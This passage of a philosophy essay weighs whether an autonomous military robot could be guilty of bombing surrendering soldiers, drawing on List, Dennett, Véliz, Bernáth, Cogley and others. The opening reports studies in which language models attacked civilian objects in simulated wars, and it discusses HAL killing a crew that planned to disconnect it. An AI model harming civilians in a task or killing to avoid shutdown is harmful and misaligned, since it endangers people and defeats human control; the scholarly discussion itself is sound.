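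Tests about war show a similar gap between recognising a wrong and avoiding it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for help with violations of the laws of war, such as targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%. But in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o and two other models choose targets in 90 simulated conflicts, and all three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Perhaps GPT-4o recognised a war crime when someone described it as one but not when it had to notice the relevant facts for itself. It might also have treated the simulation as a game.

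These are older models, but *WARBENCH* (2026) tested newer ones on 136 military scenarios and found that all of them sometimes broke the laws of war. How often a model refused did not predict how lawfully it behaved when it took part. No model refused a scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although these were as violent as scenarios set elsewhere. The region is not a moral reason to take part, so something other than moral reasons evidently affected when the models refused.

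Experiments like these can't settle whether models act intentionally, because they record only what the models do. In a doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing systems lack beliefs and desires and are far from having moral understanding, though a future system could be a moral agent. In *Against Coercion* (2026), Sekatskaya disagrees about beliefs. As a functionalist, she defines mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. She cites work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found that advanced models have an internal workspace where they work through difficult problems before producing any text. States in this workspace affect what the model then writes, much as beliefs affect what people say. This is some evidence that models have beliefs, and it is more recent than Semler's thesis. It doesn't show that they understand morality, and the effects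 of rewording somewhat support Semler's doubts about that.

### Whether a program can choose freely

A robot with all four capacities might still seem unfree, because its program determines everything it does. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that it could have free will if it met three conditions, which do not include consciousness. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that more than one course of action is open to it. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

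To decide whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether our best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent making choices. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, but a mechanical explanation works just as well and is simpler. The same is true of a chess computer. But we cannot explain people's votes and purchases by tracking their neurons, and List thinks we may not be able to explain the behaviour of a sufficiently complex AI system mechanically either.

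List thinks free will requires alternative possibilities, which many compatibilists deny, and he argues that a deterministic program can leave such possibilities open. If we describe the aircraft by listing the exact state of every circuit, the program allows only one next step. But suppose we say only that it has seen the soldiers surrender, wants to frighten the enemy and knows that guarding prisoners would be a burden. Very many arrangements of its circuits fit this description. Some may lead to bombing and others to holding fire, so both are possible under that description. List holds that this is the kind of possibility that matters for free will, because choices appear only when we describe the system as an agent.

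One might object that the aircraft was in just one of those arrangements, and from that one it could only bomb. It would seem to have options only because the description leaves out the details. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, the same is true of the pilot's brain, and List points out that explanations of human behavior in economics, history and the law all assume that people have options. List's view also helps explain how a reliable weapon "could" do otherwise, which Sparrow found mysterious. An agent can be predictable and still choose. List orders a non-alcoholic drink at every restaurant, as friends can predict, but could order wine.

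Causal control depends on what would have happened if things had been different. The aircraft's wish to frighten the enemy controlled the bombing if the aircraft would not have bombed without that wish, and would still have bombed with it in similar circumstances. The exact state of its circuits did not control the bombing in this way, since a slightly different state would usually have led to the same result.

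List does not think that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly meet all three of his conditions for free will, but we don't blame them for wrongdoing, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. List also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody anticipated. It might have free will and yet have no idea that killing is wrong. Such a drone would still need the moral concepts and moral understanding that Semler describes.

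### Why Dennett thought HAL could be a murderer

Daniel Dennett made an earlier case for machine guilt in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which MIT Press republished online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew. A killer must have a guilty mind to be guilty of murder, but Dennett notes that the law does not require a guilty mind to include any emotion. A murderer is not excused for being cold-blooded. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could also be guilty of murder, because he has purposes and beliefs.

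Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, had simple versions of these too. Dennett credits it with the win because its designers did not find the winning moves. But it was not a moral agent, partly because it could do nothing wrong on a chessboard and could not even think of cheating. It also lacked what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, the capacity to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, which he considers necessary for moral responsibility. Deep Blue could not examine its own way of playing, criticise it and decide to change it. HAL apparently could, since it says that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission, so it has a thought about one of its own thoughts and has tried to put it aside.

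This requirement adds to Semler's four capacities. Suppose the aircraft wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. If it cannot consider whether to act on that desire, or whether it should have it at all, it is at the mercy of the desire in a way that a normal adult is not. Dennett also requires a little understanding of human life, but only a little, because we blame plenty of people who are bad at imagining themselves in someone else's position.

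Dennett does not conclude that HAL was guilty, because HAL may have had an excuse. It might have suffered a breakdown like human insanity, or its training might have amounted to brainwashing. Dennett's test for brainwashing is whether an agent can still think for itself, which means being open to evidence and argument. Some philosophers raise a separate objection, that having been designed at all undermines responsibility. HAL might also claim self-defence, since the crew planned to disconnect it and it may not have known that this was reversible. The aircraft could not claim self-defence against soldiers who posed no threat to it.

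### Whether responsibility is only a useful idea

Some philosophers defend machine responsibility in a different way. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, calls their reasoning the Extension Argument, because it extends responsibility from humans to machines:

1. There is no fundamental difference between highly developed machines without feelings and adult humans that matters to moral responsibility.
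2. If there is no such difference, we should decide whether to hold either of them responsible by whether doing so has good results overall.
3. Holding such machines responsible could turn out to have good results overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, beings of that kind are morally responsible.

It follows that machines without feelings could be morally responsible. Bernáth finds the full argument in the work of the legal theorist Jaap Hage, and in Dennett's work when several of his writings are combined. Dennett's essay on HAL relies on HAL's mental capacities, but in an earlier book he argues that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them behave better.

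In *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents*, Hage (2017) appeals to science to argue that there is no relevant difference between humans and machines. Physical events seem to have only physical causes, so feelings as such do not affect what people do, and a being that lacks them does not differ in a way that matters. Hage adds that we attribute responsibility rather than discover it in the world, and that this practice is justified if it does good. A program that knew it might be held responsible could take this into account when deciding what to do. In a working paper, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (2016), Hage concludes that holding humans and machines responsible is desirable in some circumstances.

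Bernáth objects that the scientific and consequentialist parts of this argument are in tension. Most people find it plausible that feeling matters to responsibility. The argument dismisses this moral intuition on scientific grounds, but then relies on the claim that good results are what make a being responsible. That is also a moral claim, has no scientific support, and is more controversial than the intuition it replaces. If science gives us reason to distrust the intuition about feeling, it is unclear why we should trust the claim about results.

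Defenders could reply that moral intuitions are generally reliable unless science gives us a specific reason to reject one, as it does for intuitions about feeling. Bernáth answers that the scientific case would have to be very strong, and that it isn't. Physics gives us no more reason to believe that feelings exist than to believe that they cause anything. If we know from our own experience that pain exists, the same experience suggests that pain makes us pull a hand away from a hammer blow. Defenders could deny that feelings exist, but most consequentialists judge results at least partly by how people feel, so they would have little basis for calling a result good. Bernáth also doubts that anyone could work out the long-term effects of blaming machines, when philosophers can't agree on whether blaming humans does more good than harm.

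The objection is good, and the last premise of the Extension Argument is doubtful even without it. If blaming toddlers improved their behaviour enough, toddlers would count as morally responsible, although they would understand right and wrong no better than they do now.

Bernáth's charge does not apply to Semler's argument, which uses neither of the conflicting claims. Semler agrees that feelings affect how humans behave and often help them to behave well, and argues only that other processes could have the same effects. On Semler's view, the robot is responsible because it understood that the bombing was wrong and could have acted on that understanding, not because blaming it would be useful.

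Another of Bernáth's objections does apply to Semler. Suppose you blame a woman for something she did, and she agrees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but feels no guilt or shame. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, because we blame people to make them feel such things. The woman is much like Semler's zombie, which also admits its wrong and offers to make up for it. Semler concedes that the zombie argument will not persuade those who think emotion is central to responsibility. But Bernáth also says that if the woman had done something evil, you would stay angry and want her to feel worse. That seems right, and it suggests that she is responsible despite feeling nothing, since it would make no sense to want her to feel guilty unless you thought she was guilty.

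## The view that a moral agent must be able to feel

The woman in Bernáth's example feels no guilt about what she did, but presumably she can feel pain, fear and affection. A robot might never feel anything. Several philosophers hold that such a robot could not be guilty of bombing the surrendering soldiers, however well it reasoned about them. One of their arguments is that a being that has never felt anything cannot understand what is wrong with hurting someone, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Another is that we blame people partly to make them feel guilt, so it makes no sense to blame something that cannot feel it.

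The arguments about understanding and blame can lead to different conclusions about the same robot, though people often treat them as one. Suppose a robot could feel pain and pleasure during its first year, until a fault permanently removed this ability but left its memories intact. In its second year, it bombs the prisoners. It would know what pain is like, much as people who lose their sight remember colours, so the argument about understanding would give little reason to excuse it. But it would feel no guilt if anyone blamed it, so the argument about blame would still apply.

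### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use zombies, unfeeling duplicates of humans like the one in Semler's example, to argue that there is more to consciousness than the physical body. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to morality. A moral zombie does everything that a human moral agent does. It may donate to charity and defend the vulnerable, or it may insult, betray and attack people. But it takes no joy in saving a life and feels no guilt about taking one. Such a being could certainly do harm, as a hurricane can. Véliz asks whether it could also be a moral agent, and argues that the idea is incoherent. Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

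1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Something is a moral reason for a being only if the being cares about it and understands its moral significance.
3. A being that feels nothing cannot care about anything, and cannot understand what it is to be hurt.
4. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

To illustrate the point about understanding, Véliz imagines a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The woman tells it that it is hurting her and asks it to stop, and it does. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping. A person would have a reason to help because the other's arms ache, but the robot has no idea what aching arms feel like, and Véliz thinks it is only following an instruction.

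Véliz requires only that a moral agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Someone who has never given birth can still want to relieve a woman's labour pains. We use this sense to judge what we might do. When we consider an act that would injure someone, we may flinch at the memory of being injured ourselves. That reaction helps us understand the act and also moves us not to do it.

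In a related argument, Bernáth allows that a robot that looks after people might follow the rules of good care and even handle morally complex situations well, but says it would not understand why the rules are good. Every human knows from experience how much suffering indifference and rudeness can cause, and people use such experiences to revise the moral rules they grew up with. A robot without feelings could do this only indirectly, for instance by noticing that its patients complained.

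The view that a moral agent must be able to feel is somewhat persuasive. A robot without feelings could say that hurting people is wrong because they try to avoid pain. But people also try to avoid paying taxes, so this doesn't explain why pain matters so much. The natural explanation is that pain matters because of how it feels. The robot could say this too, but it would have to rely on people's word for how pain feels, which is the most important part of the explanation.

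### Understanding what one has not felt

Semler replies that a robot could have a concept of pain without feeling it, and that having the concept is enough for moral agency. Semler points out that we often understand hardships we have not lived through. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one is morally significant. A man can understand the moral significance of what women experience at work, and saying that he couldn't would excuse him too easily for ignoring it. We even understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

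Véliz could answer that all these people have felt something and are building on it. Semler calls this minimum a "kernel" of experience and doubts that it explains their understanding. If a woman who had known only ordinary sadness told someone with depression that she therefore understood what it is like, the other person would have good reason to object. Semler also cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that the morally important fact is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly what it felt like. A robot could learn these things by watching and listening.

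The depression example shows that having felt ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression, but it may still help, since someone who had never been unhappy would presumably understand depression even less. Everyone in Semler's examples can feel, so the examples cannot show what a being without feelings would understand. Semler concedes this but still asks why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how having felt pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly.

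The point about taking our word for how pain feels partly explains why that knowledge is not enough. It is harder to explain how having felt pain helps with the rest of morality. The surrendering soldiers may have died instantly, in which case the bombing was wrong mainly because it took their lives and ignored their surrender. Knowing what a burn feels like would not tell anyone why surrender should protect people. Véliz could answer that a life is worth having only because of how it feels to live it. But people disagree about what makes life worth having, and we do not excuse murderers who are mistaken about it. A robot without feelings might therefore miss part of what is wrong with cruelty but still understand enough about killing prisoners to be guilty if it killed them.

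### Whether caring has to be felt

Véliz's claim about caring comes from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we also need passions. Semler replies that desires can move an agent instead, and that an agent can have desires without feeling them. A robot could want other people to be well off, and it might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying desires about itself would bring it no pleasure.

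Semler also argues that moral motivation need not depend on feelings, because people sometimes do the right thing whether or not it will make them feel better. That doesn't follow. A man who dives into a river to save a child is not trying to make himself feel good, but the child's danger may still matter to him because he is horrified by it. Véliz's argument requires only that feelings such as horror make the danger matter to him, not that he acts in order to feel better.

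Still, caring about someone involves much more than a feeling. People who care about a friend notice small signs of trouble, keep helping when it requires sacrifice, and try to make amends when they have let the friend down. If a robot did all this, Véliz could object only that it lacked the feeling and that the feeling is essential, which is the point in dispute.

Her opponents can also argue in a circle. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that zombies can do anything we can, including deliberating and controlling themselves, so moral responsibility cannot require feeling. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If caring about other people's goodwill is one of the things we do, and caring has to be felt, then zombies can't do everything we can.

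Some philosophers think that a company can be a moral agent even though it has no feelings of its own. But, as Semler notes, its members do have feelings, and the company's agency might depend on theirs. A robot has no members, so the example of companies does not show that a robot could be a moral agent without feeling anything.

Véliz also makes a practical objection: if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who design and use them might escape blame for the harm they cause. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say, but it is not evidence that the machines are innocent. One party's guilt does not cancel another's, as in Schieman's example of Steven Green.

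### Programs that follow rules and systems that learn

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. In a passage that Bernáth quotes, they hold that acting for a reason requires a belief, a desire or some similar attitude, and they think AI has none of these. In their view, AI cannot take a child's suffering as a reason for acting, and it only produces automated responses that follow entirely from a list of programmed rules. On this view, an autonomous weapon might spare a school, but it could not do so because children were inside.

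Bernáth notices a gap in this argument. Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires are just dispositions, and a machine that behaved as we do could have those. Bernáth concludes that Purves and his colleagues must be relying on a stronger requirement, that a moral agent recognises reasons in a way that isn't automatic. Bernáth doesn't see how anyone could do this without being consciously aware of things like the child's suffering. If no one could, their argument depends on the claim that moral agents must be able to feel.

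Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that nobody can codify moral judgment, or reduce it to rules that anyone could apply. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post about their work, sets out the argument in two premises: a weapon could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable, and it is not codifiable. According to the post, they spend little time defending the first premise and seem to regard it as a fairly obvious truth about how people build robots.

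Véliz agrees that morality cannot be codified and gives an example. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinating children is right even though it makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot will eventually meet a case that the exceptions do not cover.

The premise about building robots is far from obvious for systems that learn. Some developers give a large language model written principles, but it learns how people use words like "cruel" mostly from examples in an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to be able to state the rule it ends up following. One could reply that the trained model is still a program, so it must contain rules, even if they take the form of billions of numbers. But if that counts as codifying moral judgment, a sufficiently detailed physical description of a brain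 might codify it too.

Véliz's worry about the crying children withstands criticism better. Training may teach a system something that usually coincides with kindness but differs from it in unfamiliar cases. Libert and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, which would fit this explanation. But this is a reason to doubt that a particular system has learned the right thing, and it would apply equally to a system with feelings. Semler similarly argues that if codifiability is a problem, it comes from how people program machines and not from a lack of consciousness.

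Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist by considering the consequences of its actions. This describes a conventional program, but doesn't fit recent language models well. In the experiments by Libert and colleagues, models often changed their decisions when the researchers raised the stakes, without being reprogrammed. However, Véliz's argument about moral zombies doesn't depend on this description of algorithms, because a zombie by definition responds to arguments just as a human does.

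### What psychopaths show

Psychopaths seem to offer evidence about intelligence without moral feeling. Véliz describes them as people of normal and sometimes high intelligence who show no genuine guilt or remorse and no apparent sympathy for their victims. They can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She concludes that they are not full moral agents and that general intelligence does not necessarily lead to moral agency.

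Psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so these feelings are evidently not enough to make someone a moral agent. Véliz claims only that they are necessary, because a being that felt nothing could not feel guilt or compassion. She adds that psychopaths may feel less than other people, since those who tolerate pain better also tend to be more callous.

Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality well enough but lack the motivation to follow it, in which case they are moral agents, though bad ones. Or they may fail to be moral agents because they are poor at governing their own conduct rationally, not because they lack sympathy.

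Comparisons with autism have not resolved whether a moral agent must be able to feel. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola holds that psychopaths are good at representing what others feel but poor at sharing those feelings, while autistic people are the reverse. She concludes that moral agency requires shared feeling. Jeanette Kennett had argued that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate about morality, so moral agency does not require empathy. They can't both be right about autism, so neither argument is a secure basis for conclusions about robots.

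One can exempt psychopaths from full responsibility, as Levy does, without accepting Véliz's conclusion. Véliz cites Levy's argument that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. But Levy, as Madva explains, also denies that responsibility requires feeling. These views are consistent because a being might respond to moral reasons in a way that does not involve feeling.

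A psychopath is a poor model for a robot without feelings. Psychopaths care about their own comfort and safety, which gives them motives to mistreat others that such a robot need not have. The comparison also raises a problem for the argument about understanding. Psychopaths know what pain is like, so if they still cannot see why other people's pain matters, they must lack something besides the experience of pain. The obvious candidate is sympathy, but Semler and Véliz disagree about whether sympathy has to be felt.

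### Blame that cannot hurt

Bernáth's argument about blame would apply even to a robot that understood morality perfectly:

1. A being is morally responsible only if someone could, in principle, appropriately blame it.
2. Blame is a mild form of punishment, or at least goes with a readiness to punish mildly, and it aims to make the wrongdoer feel something painful, such as guilt or shame.
3. Nothing can make a being feel guilt or shame if it cannot feel anything.
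4. So a being that cannot feel anything is not morally responsible.

Bernáth's requirement resembles Sparrow's that the punished must suffer, except that the suffering may be as slight as a moment's shame. Like Sparrow, Bernáth does not require that people be able to cause this suffering in practice. A dead murderer is still responsible, because someone could have blamed him while he was alive. But blame could never have made an unfeeling robot ashamed.

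Bernáth supports the claim about the aim of blame with the example of a woman who admits her fault and promises to do better but feels nothing, so that blaming her for a minor wrong seems pointless. But if she had come to you already sick with remorse, blaming her would have been just as pointless, because she would already feel everything you wanted her to feel. She would be no less guilty, so someone may still deserve blame even if there is no point in blaming them.

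The woman's admission and promise also give you much of what people want when they blame someone. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they should be able to interpret and respond to human expressions of blame. A robot could do this without feeling anything. Bernáth could reply that this only corrects a machine, and that real blame, unlike correction, is hostile.

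Madva defends the link between blame and feeling with Strawson's reactive attitudes, which Madva takes to consist partly of feelings. You could scold a zombie to improve its behaviour, but you could not wholeheartedly blame it if you were certain that it felt nothing. It could not resent you either. Madva finds it especially repugnant to suppose that a being could rightly blame others when nobody's blame could ever hurt it.

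In one of Madva's examples, a friend named Zed has brief spells in which he behaves normally but feels nothing. During one spell, his eyes fill with tears and he tells you that words can never express how sorry he is. When you later learn that he felt nothing, you may feel cheated and want to have the conversation again.

You probably would, which suggests that feeling matters to an apology. It is less clear that feeling matters to guilt. Suppose that during another spell Zed reads your diary, knowing that you would mind. You would hardly excuse him because he felt nothing at the time. Madva could accept this, because Zed can usually feel, and Madva thinks responsibility requires the general capacity for feeling, not a feeling on every occasion. But then Zed's case does not show why the general capacity is necessary.

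Semler argues in a doctoral thesis that an artificial agent without consciousness could be a moral agent but could not play certain roles in the moral community. Semler can therefore agree with Madva about apologies. A robot might be guilty of killing the prisoners and yet be unable to give their families the apology they wanted.

### When nobody can tell whether a robot feels

These arguments concern a robot that feels nothing, but people may be unable to tell whether a human-level robot feels anything. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms lack feelings, but says she cannot prove that rocks lack them either. She thinks that feeling may require a biological body, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who believes algorithms can feel. But she allows that caution may be appropriate if machines become very similar to us.

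Madva's claim about wholehearted blame is likewise about a being we know to be a zombie. Madva suspects that if a scientist told us that some people who acted exactly like everyone else felt nothing, we would doubt the scientist rather than withhold our sympathy or resentment, and thinks we should. Only conclusive proof would justify treating these people as things to manage. A robot's behaviour would be weaker evidence of feeling than theirs, because the robot might be made very differently from us and, if it had learned to talk from human writing, might say it was ashamed whether or not it felt anything.

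If Semler is right, this uncertainty does not affect whether the robot is guilty, which depends on what it understood and whether it could respond to moral reasons. If Véliz is right, people who do not know whether the robot can feel do not know whether it is a moral agent. They would be mistaken to conclude that it is not one, just as a court that cannot tell whether a defendant was sane has not established that he was insane. Evidence that the robot was conscious would not settle the matter either, because Véliz thinks a being could conceivably have experiences without any pleasure, pain or emotion, and she thinks these feelings matter most for moral agency.

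The uncertainty also affects how people may treat the robot. Suppose that Véliz is right and that there is a one in five chance that the robot can feel pleasure and pain. There is then at least a four in five chance that it is not guilty of anything, but punishing a robot that cannot feel would not hurt it. The greater danger is that the robot can feel and is punished while innocent, since a being can feel pain without understanding right and wrong, as a dog does. Treating the robot as a mere tool is risky too. Véliz believes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, so if the robot might be an agent, it might also be something that people can wrong. To show that hurting it would not wrong it, they would need good evidence that it felt nothing, not just a lack of evidence that it felt something.

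## The view that a robot can be held responsible, but not as humans are

According to most of the arguments so far, the robot is either guilty, as a human pilot would be, or exempt, as a toddler is. Other writers think it could be somewhere in between. For example, it might deserve blame even though nobody could wrong it, or be accountable without being responsible. Most of these views have the advantage that they can be applied without knowing whether the robot feels anything. But they also leave out part of what people ordinarily mean by holding someone responsible, and what remains may not be enough for the robot to answer for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers.

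### Machine guilt

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that to be useful among people, a robot must be able to interpret blame and respond to it. Even a supermarket's self-checkout machines need a human nearby, because customers do things that fixed rules don't anticipate. A robot doing harder work among people would have to learn from experience. People learn how to act in new situations partly because others criticise them, or threaten to shun them, when they get it wrong.

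To do this, the robot needs what Cogley calls "machine guilt", a state that records that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that causes it to revise its assessment of what it may do in future. Human guilt also partly serves to correct errors. It usually hurts as well, but Cogley thinks engineers could leave the hurt out of machine guilt. Even humans can feel pain without finding it unpleasant, so a machine could presumably register damage, or a wrong, without minding it.

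Such a robot might learn from recordings and simulations of battles, with people scoring each possible action as more or less morally right. Where the scorers disagreed, the robot would be uncertain, much as people are. Cogley adapts this idea from a proposal for teaching self-driving cars how to crash. He admits that the engineering is hard and that such robots are a long way off.

They would also have narrower abilities than a human-level robot. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, cannot play chess, and Cogley expects a military robot to distinguish combatants from civilians but not students from professors. Cogley thinks nobody could wrong such a robot, because it would lack both general abilities and pain. A human-level robot has general abilities by definition, so the same conclusion about it would have to rest on the absence of pain alone.

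### Why it would deserve blame

Cogley holds that someone deserves blame if blaming them can properly serve the functions of blame. One function is to mark an act as wrong, which is appropriate whenever the target did wrong. Another is to tell wrongdoers that they did wrong, in the hope that they will admit it. A robot with machine guilt could admit its wrongdoing, and could report that it was changing how it made decisions.

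Cogley describes two versions of the bombing. In one, the robot fails to see that all the soldiers are surrendering. (An attacker need not stop firing if only some of a unit are trying to surrender.) This is an error, and if the engineers took proper care, there may be nobody to blame. In the other version, the robot sees the white flags and bombs the soldiers anyway, because enemy troops had recently faked a surrender and inflicted serious losses. That history might justify approaching the soldiers carefully, but not killing them. Cogley holds that the robot deserves blame for this. When its commanders condemned the bombing, machine guilt would record it as a grave wrong, and the robot would give much more weight to the next surrender.

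Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges, which can collapse without anyone being at fault, suits the first version better than the second. To show why, Cogley imagines a human battalion trained so well that it endangers civilians less than any earlier battalion. If one of its soldiers commits a war crime, we still want to know whether that soldier deserves punishment, however good the battalion's record is. Cogley thinks the same is true of a robot that chooses what to do.

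This is convincing about robots that really choose to do wrong, but machine guilt alone doesn't show that a robot can make such a choice. A dog scolded for stealing food may slink away and steal less, but we don't think it is morally to blame. Cogley could reply that the dog doesn't represent stealing as wrong. But then we need to know whether the robot represents the bombing as wrong or only as something its commanders dislike. Suppose the commanders were so angry about the faked surrender that they praised the bombing. A robot that tracked only their approval would learn to bomb prisoners, while a soldier with a conscience might know that the praise was undeserved. To deserve blame, the robot would have to be able to tell fair criticism from unfair, which takes something like the moral understanding that Semler requires. A human-level robot might have that understanding, but it would need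 it in addition to machine guilt.

### Punishment without suffering

Cogley concedes that, strictly speaking, punishment must harm the offender. He therefore uses the term "punishment*" for treating a robot as we would treat a human offender, by disabling or destroying it in a way that expresses condemnation, even though it cannot suffer.

He then asks why we want punishment to hurt. One answer is that humans need the pain of guilt in order to learn. If a robot can learn without it, punishing* the robot achieves the same good with fewer moral drawbacks. Another answer is that we enjoy hurting people who have done harm, and Cogley thinks that wish deserves no weight. These answers leave out the retributivist who takes no pleasure in anyone's pain but thinks that a murderer deserves to suffer. Such a person would think that punishing* the aircraft fails to do justice. Cogley does mention serious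 doubts about retributivism, and accepts that if it makes no sense to punish* robots, we should closely re-examine how we punish humans.

Punishment* can be more than repair with a reprimand added. Suppose the army has a hundred aircraft running the same program, and one of them bombs the prisoners. All hundred need the same change to correct the fault, but only one has done anything to deserve punishment. Destroying that one would not correct it, since a destroyed robot learns nothing, but it could still express condemnation. Cogley says that it would show the enemy that the army takes their soldiers' lives seriously.

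Whether destroying a robot amounts to punishment depends partly on what the robot wants. If the robot is the one with the telescope, destroying it ends a project of its own, and someone who thinks punishment must be burdensome but need not cause suffering could reasonably call that punishment without qualification.

At the end of the essay, Cogley weakens the case for punishment* by pointing out that engineers could make robots that undergo machine guilt as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Punishing* these robots would teach them nothing more. The main remaining reason to punish* them would be to send a message to other people, and the prisoners' families might find a general's resignation more convincing than the loss of a replaceable aircraft.

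### Responsibility as reliable behaviour

Cogley thinks a robot must be able to respond to blame to be held responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that an even simpler ability is enough. Like Strawson, Gogoshin looks at how people actually hold one another responsible, and concludes that the practice requires much less than philosophers suppose.

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it, which stings, so the man keeps his promise next time. But the resentment isn't why breaking the promise was wrong, since it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. Gogoshin infers that blame works directly on behaviour, by attaching something unpleasant to the wrong act, and can't ensure that anyone acts for the right reason. Praise can't ensure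 this either, because we often praise helpful people without knowing whether they only wanted to impress someone. Gogoshin writes that in this respect we are "programming one another" when we praise and blame.

On this view, anyone who can reliably follow moral norms is morally responsible. Designers could build a robot that meets this standard without making it sensitive to pleasure or pain. The robot would lack what Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, which means being moved directly by moral reasons. Many humans may lack it too, and Gogoshin thinks a stricter standard would exclude many people we now hold responsible.

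We can care about more than behaviour even though, as Gogoshin rightly says, behaviour is all we can observe. A doctor who takes a patient's temperature is interested in the infection. Similarly, in Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand, we resent the contempt rather than the movement. Gogoshin agrees that we value good motives and argues only that our practices are bad at detecting them. That is a reason to blame people cautiously, but it doesn't show that motives are irrelevant to whether they are responsible.

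The view also has an odd consequence, because Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them and so are not responsible. An aircraft that had spared prisoners for years and then bombed one column of them might be responsible, while one that bombed every column it found would not be. The same would be true of human soldiers, but most people think a habitual war criminal is more guilty than a first offender.

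Gogoshin accepts that blaming a robot would leave a "blame vacuum", since the robot could not feel guilty and nobody could really forgive it. But someone can be responsible even when there is no point in blaming them. We already deal with people who can't give us what we want from blame, such as some people with addictions or mental disorders. For them and for robots, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that help victims and either help wrongdoers make amends or stand in for them. The prisoners' families might well benefit from such an institution. But it would not show that the robot was responsible, because governments can also compensate earthquake victims.

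Gogoshin also discusses Daniel Tigard's proposal that there are three kinds of responsibility, and that a robot might have one without the others. An act can reflect someone's character, their judgment about what there was reason to do, or their regard for other people. The aircraft might be responsible in the second way even if it was incapable of regard for anyone, because one could ask it to defend its judgment that the surrender didn't matter. This would help explain why people feel torn about whether to hold it responsible.

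### Responsibility as something people assign

Hellström (2012), in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, asks when people will treat a robot as if it were responsible, leaving aside whether it really could be. He argues that they will do so more as its "autonomous power" grows, meaning the amount and level of action, interaction and decision it can manage on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous, since nobody tells it when to explode, but has very little autonomous power because exploding is all it can do. A robot that could take an order such as "Secure that hill" and work out the rest would have far more. Hellström sees the same pattern among people, since politicians have more options and more responsibility than soldiers under strict orders.

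This is plausible as a prediction, but autonomous power isn't what makes someone guilty. A private guarding prisoners has almost no say in how the war goes, but he is a murderer if he shoots one for fun. A robot could have enormous autonomous power without any idea that killing is wrong. Hellström himself warns that being inclined to assign responsibility doesn't mean we are justified in doing so. He suggests that research on this tendency could help designers discourage it where it is unwanted.

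He is more sympathetic to blaming robots that learn. He replies to Sparrow that learning makes it harder to blame developers and users, but also makes it more reasonable to assign responsibility to the robot. If praise and blame change what the robot does, it may make sense to "punish" it (the quotation marks are his). Commanders and politicians might still share responsibility with the robot, as parents share it with small children.

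### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a system can be a moral agent without being responsible. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, roughly the set of features an observer chooses to describe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. None of this requires free will or mental states, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

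A bomber that learns would easily qualify. If the threshold is that it never attacks people who have surrendered, bombing the column makes the bomber evil. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable, as the source of the evil, but not responsible. Holding it accountable gives the army a reason to take it out of service without first debating whether it has a mind, but does nothing to close the responsibility gap.

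*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues that a machine is not a moral agent if it cannot alter the table of instructions that controls it, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. An officer who uses an aircraft of this kind may see it as making its own decisions, but its designer can also see the table and may know that the aircraft cannot alter it. This argument is weaker for a robot that can rewrite its own instructions.

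### Judging by appearances

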